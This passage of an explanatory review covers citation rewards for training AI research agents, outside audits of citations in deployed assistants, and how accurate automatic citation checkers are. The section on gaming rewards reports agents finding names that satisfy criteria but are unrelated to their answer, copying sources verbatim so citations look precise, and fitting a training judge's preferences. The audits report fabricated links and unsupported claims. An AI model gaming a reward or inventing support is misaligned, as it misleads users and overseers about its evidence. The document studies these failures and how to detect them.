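However, this formula doesn't penalize a report for leaving out a study that contradicts it. Only the rubric can penalize selective quotation, and only if one of its criteria calls for the missing evidence. The judge also looks at all the passages for a claim together, so a claim with one good citation and several useless ones could still get full marks. Citation precision, as Liu, Zhang and Liang defined it, counts each citation separately.

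The judge also has to decide which claims need a citation. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. The best of 11 models agreed with them 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Every model chose sentences containing numbers less often than people did. Only one person judged each pair, so it isn't clear how often two people would have agreed.

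Ando and Harada then trained five models directly on people's choices. Agreement rose by about 9% to 12% in three of them and fell slightly in the other two. This kind of training can change where a model puts its citations, but it doesn't test whether the sources support the claims.

### Did the citation reward cause the improvement?

DR Tulu's citations improved a great deal during reinforcement learning. So did those of another eight-billion-parameter agent, which Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained with this reward:

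R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

The table shows citation precision and recall on a test of scientific questions. The figures for DR Tulu at steps 1,000 and 1,900 come from Zhu and colleagues, and the other two come from Shao and colleagues, so small differences between rows may mean little.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 65.3% | 51.6% |
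| DR Tulu, step 1,000 | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| DR Tulu, step 1,900 | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| DR Tulu, step 4,000 | 90.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepRubric before reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepRubric, step 140 | 91.5% | 72.2% |

One language model judged DR Tulu during training and a different one judged it in this test, so the improvement isn't just from learning what one judge scores highly. However, two models can make the same mistakes.

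These results don't show that the citation reward was responsible, because the rubric, format and search rewards were active too. To isolate its effect, Shao and colleagues made two copies of the model at step 650 and trained both to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. The copy without it averaged slightly higher across four benchmarks, at 61.2 against 60.6. On the scientific questions, where precision and recall make up half the score, the two copies were almost equal, at 86.7 and 86.4.

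Both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, and by then the reward had stopped rising. The experiment shows that a model can keep citing well for another 650 steps without the reward. That doesn't mean the reward has no effect, because the experiment didn't test whether the model would have learned to cite well without it.

In the main training run, Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off at step 650, partly because frequent calls to the judge slowed training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because the model's citations had got worse. Citations seem to get worse slowly without the reward, so a developer might save money by applying it only some of the time, as long as they keep measuring the citations.

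Zhu and colleagues used the same mix of rewards in all their rubric comparisons, so those comparisons can't isolate the effect of the citation reward either.

### Requiring a chain of evidence

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of an evidence reward. Its method, CaRR, uses puzzle-like questions that have a short, known answer and require several linked facts. A simple made-up example is "Which river flows through the city where this novel's author was born?" Before training, a language model splits the question into criteria with blanks for the hidden names. The three criteria here are that the author wrote the novel, that the author was born in the city, and that the river flows through the city.

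After the agent has searched the web and replied, a judge model checks its final response in three steps.

The judge first checks the response for the hidden names. A criterion moves to the next step only if the response gives every hidden name in it, so an agent that answers "the Danube" without naming the author or the city gets no credit.

Next, the judge checks whether the cited pages fully support each criterion with the names filled in. It reads only the parts of those pages that the agent saw during its search, so an invented address provides no support. The judge pools all the cited pages, so an agent could improve its chances by citing everything it came across. To prevent this, the program takes at most 20 addresses from a response.

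The last step tests whether the supported facts are connected to the answer. The program starts at the answer and moves to any supported criterion that mentions it, then to the other names in that criterion, and so on. Criteria it can't reach don't count. Suppose the agent has good sources for the author and the birthplace but only guesses the river. Two of the three criteria have support, but neither is linked to the river, so the evidence score is 0. If the agent has sources for everything except the birthplace, only the criterion about the river counts, and the score is 1/3.

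The agent writes several responses to each question. If A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, E is a response's evidence score, and E_best is the highest evidence score in the group, the reward is:

R = 0.7 × A + 0.3 × A × (E / E_best)

A correct answer with the highest evidence score in its group earns 1. One with half that score earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and one with no evidence earns 0.7. A wrong answer earns 0, however well it cites its sources.

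Training then favours responses that score above their group's average. If every response in a group is correct, a reward for correctness alone gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. But the evidence score still separates careful responses from lucky guesses.

This reward requires someone to know the right answer in advance. Zhang and colleagues used 2,234 questions that a program had built from a network of known facts. Most requests for a research report don't come with a known answer. But without one, a wrong answer could earn a high reward, because a vague clue may fit several people and there may be pages to support each of them.

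### What the evidence reward added

Zhang and colleagues also trained the same models with a reward for correct answers only. They compared the evidence in responses from a 30-billion-parameter model on a subset of difficult search questions, which averaged 10.1 criteria each.

| Average per response | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for correct answers only | Rewarded for evidence too |
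|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Criteria with all names given | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Criteria that cited pages support | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Supported criteria linked to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Rewarding the model only for correct answers made its evidence worse. It learned to settle on an answer from the last few clues without checking the others. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding correctness made a model's mistakes less misleading, but it evidently doesn't teach a model to show good evidence when it is right. The model trained with the evidence reward supported its answers slightly better than the original model did, and clearly better than the model trained only for correct answers.

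The evidence reward also helped the agent find correct answers. The next table gives a smaller model's accuracy, averaged over four sets of search questions.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 30.3% |
| Correct answers only | 28.7% |
| Evidence weight of 0.1 | 30.8% |
| Evidence weight of 0.3 | 36.6% |
| Evidence weight of 0.5 | 32.4% |
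| Weight of 0.3, without the check for names | 34.3% |
| Weight of 0.3, without the check for links to the answer | 31.9% |
| Weight of 0.3, with evidence rewards for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

In these tests the agent could work with twice as much text as in training. With the same limit as in training, rewarding only correct answers did raise average accuracy, from 22.8% to 27.8%, but adding the evidence reward raised it to 32.8%.

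Zhang and colleagues report that giving evidence too much weight in the reward interfered with the model's learning to find the right answer. Rewarding evidence for wrong answers did the most harm. Early in training, when a group of responses might contain few correct ones, a wrong response with good citations could score above the group's average, so training made similar responses more likely. The same could happen with a reward for cited reports, where no one knows which conclusions are wrong.

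### How models game these rewards

A model can find ways to earn a reward for evidence without supporting its answer. In the last table's row without links to the answer, for example, agents learned to find names that fitted individual criteria but had nothing to do with their final answer. Each match could have a genuine source, so checking citations one at a time wouldn't have caught the problem.

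Shao and colleagues describe another shortcut, in which an agent copies retrieved text word for word to make its citations look precise. They try to stop this by changing the rubric during training. At each step, a language model compares several of the agent's reports and writes new criteria, including some that penalize undesirable behaviour it detects. The program then drops criteria on which all the reports score the same and keeps those that best separate them. This can catch a shortcut that nobody foresaw, but only after the agent has started using it and only if the model writing the criteria detects it.

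High rewards in training weren't a reliable sign of good reports either. Shao and colleagues trained one version of the agent without first showing it examples of good research. This version earned higher rewards in training than the one that had seen examples, but did much worse on separate tests. They suggest the agent may have learned the training judge's preferences, though the tests also used different criteria.

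A rubric can also miss errors in facts that it doesn't mention. Zhu and colleagues changed three to five facts, such as names or dates, in each of 750 reports, then checked whether a rubric scored the original higher than the altered version. Rubrics written from the question and some search results failed this test in 99 cases, compared with 46 for Zhu and colleagues' own rubrics. The researchers had gathered the evidence first and written both the question and the criteria from it, so more of their criteria named specific facts. Even with their rubrics, about one altered report in 16 scored at least as well as the original, and a model could have been rewarded for those errors.

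### Whether training reduced fabricated support

None of these experiments gives a separate figure for fabricated support before and after training. Wen and colleagues describe invented evidence from both stages but don't count it. Menick and colleagues made invented quotes impossible, so GopherCite's scores can't show whether ratings would have discouraged them. The precision and recall figures for DR Tulu and DeepRubric cover both stages, but an invented source lowers them in the same way as a real source that doesn't support the claim.

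The figures from Zhang and colleagues come closest. Before reinforcement learning, the larger model's cited pages did not support about 23% of the criteria for which it had given all the names. Training with a reward for correct answers only raised this share to 29%, while training with the evidence reward lowered it to 20%. The model probably invented some of these unsupported statements, but others may have been true statements for which it cited the wrong page or none.

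The program that computes DR Tulu's reward already calculates V, the share of cited passages that exist, for every report. A developer who uses this reward could record V before and after training with little extra work. This would show how often the model invents a source, but not how often it misreports a real one.

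## Audits of citations in deployed AI systems

Developers can count invented sources while they train a model, and outsiders can check the citations in its answers once the product is released. These outside audits suggest that most links in AI answers lead to real pages on the right subject, but that those pages often don't support the claims they are cited for. Software can find and replace most broken links, but this does little about working links that don't support their claims.

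### AI search engines in 2023

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines and paid 34 people to read the answers and the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Liu and colleagues defined these measures as citation recall and citation precision, respectively.

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
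|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The annotators rated each answer's usefulness before they checked its citations. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness ratings, while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest ratings. The correlation between citation precision and usefulness was −0.96, though across only four systems. Liu and colleagues suggest that systems with accurate citations copied heavily from their sources, and that copied text may not answer the question. For example, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. A reward model trained on these usefulness ratings could have learned to give higher scores to answers with worse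 citations.

### Three checks on 14 models

In 2026, Onweller and colleagues tested research agents built on 14 models and used language models as judges. For 12 of the 14, more than 94% of links worked. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the cited pages supported 39% to 77% of claims, depending on the model. The table shows seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
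|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on all three checks.

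The last column depends heavily on how the judge worked. The judge gave a claim 1 if the page supported it or was consistent with it, and 0 if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it, or left the judge uncertain. A claim that failed may be true, and the page may even support it in a passage the judge found unclear. A claim that passed may also lack support, because the page only had to be consistent with it. The judge that rated relevance read at most 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words, so it could miss relevant material further down. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the judge that checked facts.

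Their program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a model wrote two sentences of its own reasoning and cited a page for the third, the page had to support all three. This probably lowered the scores of models that cite sparingly. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the fact judge's decisions by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. Each model may have attempted only 30 of the 130 questions, since every model's success rate is a multiple of 1/30.

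### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the agents could make.

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links kept working and pages stayed on topic more than 92% of the time at every limit. Onweller and colleagues reported an average drop in support of about 42%, the mean of a 62-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6. They think agents with more sources are more likely to mix up which source a fact came from. But an agent that searches more may also write more, with more uncited sentences for the program to attach to a later citation. Some scores may also be based on very few citations, since 11 out of 14 would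 give 78.6%.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found a different pattern in newer systems. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate their findings more, but within a single system the number of documents had almost no correlation with overstatement (0.03). An agent can search many times and cite little, so both results could be right.

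### Conclusions that go beyond the sources

Singha Roy and colleagues assessed only each report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched all the documents the report cited for supporting evidence, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (a fair reflection of the evidence) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially stronger or broader than the evidence justified. These are the results for the largest of their four sets of questions.

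| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open agent) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open agent) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

About 90% of DR Tulu's citations supported their claims in earlier tests, yet most of its conclusions in this audit were too strong. The questions were different, but the results are compatible because DR Tulu's citation reward didn't penalize leaving out contrary evidence.

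This method can detect selective quotation when the missing evidence is in a document that the report cites somewhere, but not when the agent never cited the contrary study. Singha Roy and colleagues also found that Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and that engaging with full documents can reduce overstatement. But Luna overstated less than most of the other systems, so how much of its sources a system reads can't explain all the differences in overstatement.

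### Invented links and how many a check removes

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested whether links existed. When a page didn't load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They called the link stale if the archive had a copy and invented if it didn't. A link to a real page would therefore count as invented if the page went offline before the archive saved it.

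Across ten models and agents that are now fairly old, the share of links that failed to load ranged from 5.4% to 18.5%. The share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links were broken, but about two-thirds of those had once led to real pages. Every broken link from four other OpenAI models was invented, which suggests that these models sometimes wrote addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results.

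The researchers then gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions.

| Model | Broken links before | Broken links after | Labelled "likely hallucinated" | Impossible to classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 20.2% |

The last two columns are shares of all the links a model proposed. They may include links it later replaced, which could explain why GPT-5.1's figure of 1.8% is higher than the 0.6% of links still broken at the end.

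The unclassified links are a bigger gap. Many websites block automated visitors, so the tool can't tell whether a page exists. When the researchers opened 600 such links from an earlier run in a real browser, 89% were live or just blocked and 11% were dead. If the same proportion of unclassified links was dead here, that adds about 2% of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude. A link check therefore removed most broken links, but for some models probably more than 1% of the remaining links were still broken.

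The model also has to act on the result. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing flagged links, and 7.5% of its links were still broken at the end.

Rao and colleagues didn't test whether the new links supported the claims. A model could pass the tool's check by replacing a dead link with any live page. The audit by Onweller and colleagues suggests that this matters, because nearly all of GPT-5 Mini's links worked but only 38.9% of its claims had support.

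### References in medicine and science

Medical audits usually check references to journal articles instead of web links. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions and collected 2,736 references from ChatGPT-5. They classified 7.1% as fabricated, which included any study missing from PubMed, the main medical database. Only 49.3% of references were correct in all seven details checked, such as title, authors and page numbers, though a small error in a title counted as much as a completely wrong title. The graders didn't check whether the studies supported ChatGPT's advice.

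A model can also have a low fabrication rate because its citations are vague. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested answers about surgery for a birth defect. None of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 references was fabricated, but 34 mentioned guidelines without enough detail to look them up, and reviewers could fully verify only three. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 references. All 47 references from OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors, were verifiable.

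Real references can be irrelevant too. *BizSage* (2026) compares its developers' business research system, also called BizSage, with rival agents. One rival, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five references across 20 outputs, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. A program that only checks whether references exist would have passed almost all of the agent's references.

### Where in an agent the mistake starts

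Research agents often divide the work among several models. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced errors through three such open-source systems. They compared an unsupported sentence in the final report with what the orchestrator had received. If the sentence was faithful to that input, they repeated the test on the agent before it.

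| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were citation mistakes, where the orchestrator's material supported the sentence but the right citation was missing from that material or from the report. MS-Agent sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of the original source. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often invented a statistic and cited a real source that didn't contain it.

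Agents that summarized one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences or extracts checked. AI-Q's researcher, which combined several documents, made mistakes in 70.8% of sentences. So Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researcher's notes to AI-Q's orchestrator with extracts from single documents. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much. Each recall figure has a standard error of about four points, so chance could account for some of the gain. The method's labels also matched those of human annotators for only 76% of 50 sentences.

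Chatbots also seem to lose citations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that search results an answer never cited often supported its claims. For ChatGPT, these claims scored almost as high for accuracy as properly cited claims (3.33 against 3.47), while claims with no support anywhere scored lower. A rater who credits only claims supported by a citation would therefore mark down some true statements along with the unsupported ones.

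### News answers and search summaries

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a large audit of news answers by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). Journalists from public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A summary under the same title by DW, Germany's international broadcaster, reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had at least one significant problem in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The 31% figure combines missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it doesn't show how many sources were invented.

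*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit of the AI summaries above Google's search results. Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building systems that check AI answers, did the audit for the New York Times. Of 1,609 summaries, 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and had support for every claim. Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

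The audit also found that the sources supported about 68% of claims in summaries with the right answer and about half of claims in summaries with the wrong one. This is rough evidence that support was only a weak sign that a summary's answer was right.

### Why the rates don't fit on one scale

The two audits measured different things in different ways, so their results, 74.5% citation precision in 2023 and a range of 39% to 77% in 2026, do not establish a decline.

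Some audits count claims, some count citations and others count whole answers. In Oumi's data, sources supported 67% of claims but fully supported far fewer summaries, because summaries averaged three claims and one unsupported claim was enough for a summary to fail. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being supported, only 35% of ten-claim answers would be fully supported.

The text a checker reads matters at least as much. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back up clinical claims with exact quotes. By the strict measure, Claude Opus 5 fully supported 37.1% of its claims. The figure rose to 85.1% when the researchers also looked for missing evidence in the sections the model had read. Oumi's checker read only the fragments of a page that Google's links pointed to, so support elsewhere on the page didn't count. Different checkers can also disagree about the same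 text.

Scores are also lower on harder questions. In 2023, citation recall was 63.4% on search questions with short answers and 44.3% on essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. AI-Q's recall was 58.7% in one of Hirsch and colleagues' experiments and 64.5% in another that used more questions.

Many researchers test a model through its API, the interface for outside programs, rather than through the product people use. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared the two on questions about mental health and found no citations in 19.8% of API responses and 7.3% of product responses. GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only about half of the API requests and cited 31 websites in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. Google's model and product were much more alike. An API audit may therefore describe one company's product fairly well and another's badly.

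No existing benchmark traces a claim through its citation and the cited passage to the reliability of the source, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

### What an audit without a comparison group can't show

Most of these audits measure failures in one set of answers. They can't show whether asking for citations reduced fabricated support, because nobody collected answers from the same system without that request. They also can't show whether people would have done better, because nobody gave people the same questions and graded their answers by the same rules. Reviews of medical journals have found that human authors make citation errors too.

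GPT-4o mini fabricated 7.9% of references in one study, and ChatGPT-5 fabricated 7.1% in a later one. Bernstein and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement, because the questions, accounts and browsing conditions were different. They also didn't control or record when ChatGPT searched the web, so they can't say whether searching reduced fabrication.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Rao and colleagues compared links with and without the checking tool on the same questions, and Hirsch and colleagues changed one part of AI-Q at a time. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that the model gave more verifiable references at a higher reasoning setting.

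Oumi compared two versions of Google's summaries on the same 158 questions. The share of correct summaries rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The change of model may be the cause, but Oumi collected the two sets of summaries months apart, and Google could have changed how it selects sources in the meantime.

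## How accurate automatic citation checkers are

Most audits of AI products, and many of the rewards used to train research agents, use a language model to decide whether a page supports a claim. These citation checkers are accurate enough to rank systems, but their verdicts on single citations are much less reliable, and two checkers can produce very different error rates for the same answers.

### Four steps and how each goes wrong

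A checker splits an answer into claims, fetches the cited source, finds the passages relevant to each claim, and judges whether they support it fully, partly or not at all.

Mistakes in splitting an answer into claims are hard to detect, because a claim that this first step drops never gets checked. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal assistant that checks the claims in its own answers. Two people with legal training tested the checker, but they labelled only the claims it had extracted, so the test couldn't show which claims the checker had missed.

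A checker may call a real source fake if it can't find it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a model with web search to check whether references existed. The model's searches got worse during the study and it began failing to confirm real works, so Naboulsi treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds.

Some checkers save time by reading only the start of a source. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that this shortcut makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher. Its main checker read each passage in overlapping 600-character windows and accepted the claim if any window supported it. Searching for passages that share words with the claim takes less computation, but in the paper's data, passages that contradicted a claim shared about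 as many words with it as passages that supported it.

Partial support is the hardest judgement. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI answer said that Taylor Swift became less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage, about an earlier break-up, quoted someone who called her "way less naive" now. GPT-4o labelled this partial support, while a trained human assessor labelled it no support. The passage supports "less naive" but not the claim about her choices, so careful readers could easily differ.

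### How often checkers and people agree

The Swift example comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation of search systems. In 2024, GPT-4o and human assessors supplied by the US standards agency NIST assigned one of three labels to sentences from 45 systems that look up documents before answering. When the assessors couldn't see GPT-4o's label, they chose the same one 56% of the time.

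Some of those matches were luck. Researchers usually allow for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The label counts that Thakur and colleagues report imply chance agreement of about 34%, so κ was about 0.33. The assessors chose "no support" for 35% of the sentences, while GPT-4o chose it for only 18%.

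| Who is compared | Same label | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with legal training (Qian and colleagues) | 88.5% | 0.85 |
| Legal checker and those two people, where they agreed | 45.8% | 0.28 |
| Two graduate students (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*) | – | 0.71 |
| Research-report checker and the final human labels | 76% | 0.62 |
| NIST assessors and GPT-4o (Thakur and colleagues) | 56% | About 0.33 |

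People don't always agree with each other either. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the cases where GPT-4o and the assessor differed. Where the assessor had worked unaided, this person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the assessor 31%. Even if this person had accepted every label that GPT-4o and the assessor shared, this person and the assessor would have agreed only about 70% of the time.

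Assessors sometimes overlooked support in the middle of a passage, or seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit because the passage had a similar theme. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the assessors. That could mean GPT-4o was right, or that the two models make the same mistakes.

In another part of the study, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and they agreed with it 72% of the time. This isn't good evidence that GPT-4o was accurate, because the label may have swayed them and the topics were different.

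The legal checker is better at identifying which claims need attention than its κ of 0.28 suggests. It flagged 88% of the claims that both annotators thought were less than fully supported, and 80% of its flags were right. It would probably catch a smaller share in ordinary use. Qian and colleagues sampled equally from the checker's four labels, so only a quarter of the claims in the sample had passed the check. If most claims pass in practice, a larger share of the inadequately supported ones will pass too.

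Checkers are better at comparing whole systems than at judging individual citations, because a system's score averages many judgements and some of the errors cancel out. GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 2024 systems in a similar order, with a rank correlation above 0.79. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, with more disagreement on individual topics.

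### Paying for a stronger checker

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 624 citations from a long report. They had planted errors in many of the report's claims, such as calling a Taylor series a finite sum when it was infinite in the source. Six models labelled every citation, and a human reviewer checked the labels.

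The eight models were statistically indistinguishable at judging factual support, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. Their agreement with the final labels (κ) ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. All of them rejected most of the planted errors, from about 86% of the subtlest to nearly all of the plain reversals. Rejecting good citations was the more common mistake, and the models rejected 18% to 47% of them.

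A single accuracy score can hide this difference. The table compares two models with similar F1 scores. F1 here combines the share of good citations that a model accepted with the share of its acceptances that were right. The middle column is calculated from the other published figures.

| Checker | Bad citations caught | Good citations rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | About 86% | 18% | 0.67 |
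| GPT-OSS-120B | About 98% | 47% | 0.65 |

A research agent trained with the second checker would get no reward for almost half of its good citations, and Leung and colleagues warn that it might learn to hedge or cite less. The rejection rates are rough estimates because only about 115 of the citations were good. Two of the tested models also helped produce the labels.

### One set of answers, several error rates

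Goo and colleagues compared five checkers, most of them older or smaller than those in the previous test. They first measured accuracy on SciFact, a set of scientific claims and passages with human labels. They then ran the checkers on answers from AI research systems. The share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending largely on the checker. The last column below covers 300 citations that three of the checkers all judged.

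| Checker | Supported claims accepted (SciFact) | Unsupported claims caught (SciFact) | Citations flagged in AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 4.3% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% | – |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 6.7% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | – |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% | 17.7% |

The three checkers mostly agreed about which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation as unsupported, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. A published rate of unsupported citations therefore means little unless the publisher names the checker and says how much of each source it read.

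### The arithmetic of checker error

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 citations are truly unsupported. A checker catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Supported | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 17% of citations as unsupported, but only 10% are. Only 80 of its 170 flags (47%) are correct. Good citations outnumber bad ones nine to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of the good ones produces more flags than catching most of the bad ones.

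If the developer knows both error rates, they can work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For citations it becomes:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is the true rate. With these error rates, the checker reports too many unsupported citations when the true rate is below a third and too few when it is above.

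In practice, the developer has to estimate the checker's error rates from human-labelled citations. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled citations, the corrected figure of 10% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 18%. Labelling 200 random citations from the system and ignoring the checker would give a narrower interval, about 6% to 14%. So with a checker like this one, the correction saves work only if the developer can reuse the error rates for other systems.

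Reusing a judge's error rates across models is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied models that judged exam answers right or wrong. The denominator of the formula, the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. For one judge marking biology answers, it was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models can make the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that appears to confirm the wrong ranking. Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting the denominator separately for each model.

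Figures from Goo and colleagues show that a checker's error rates can differ greatly between a benchmark and AI answers. GPT-4o rejected 54% of the supported claims in SciFact, yet flagged only 6.7% of all citations in the AI answers. Putting the SciFact error rates into the formula gives an impossible result, a true rate of unsupported citations below −100%, so GPT-4o must have rejected a far smaller share of good citations in the AI answers than in SciFact.

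### A guarantee on missed citations

Goo and colleagues also propose a way to limit how many unsupported citations get past an imperfect checker. It needs a checker that gives each citation a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the source is to support the claim. The developer collects citations that people have labelled unsupported, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at position

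k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where n is the number of these citations and α is the share of unsupported citations the developer is willing to miss. The checker then flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

With 199 labelled citations and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 180th score. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as the other 199, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 200 positions. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 180, so the checker will flag it at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor checker, but a poor checker has to flag many supported citations too.

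The guarantee is an average over possible sets of labelled citations, so a particular threshold may do worse. It doesn't limit false flags or show that a claim is true. Goo and colleagues compared their checker's verdicts with the yes or no conclusions of medical studies and found agreement close to chance.

They recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system under test. But only unsupported citations count towards the threshold, and a sample of flagged citations leaves out the unsupported ones that the checker accepts. A random sample would include them, but if 10% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 such citations means labelling about 2,000.

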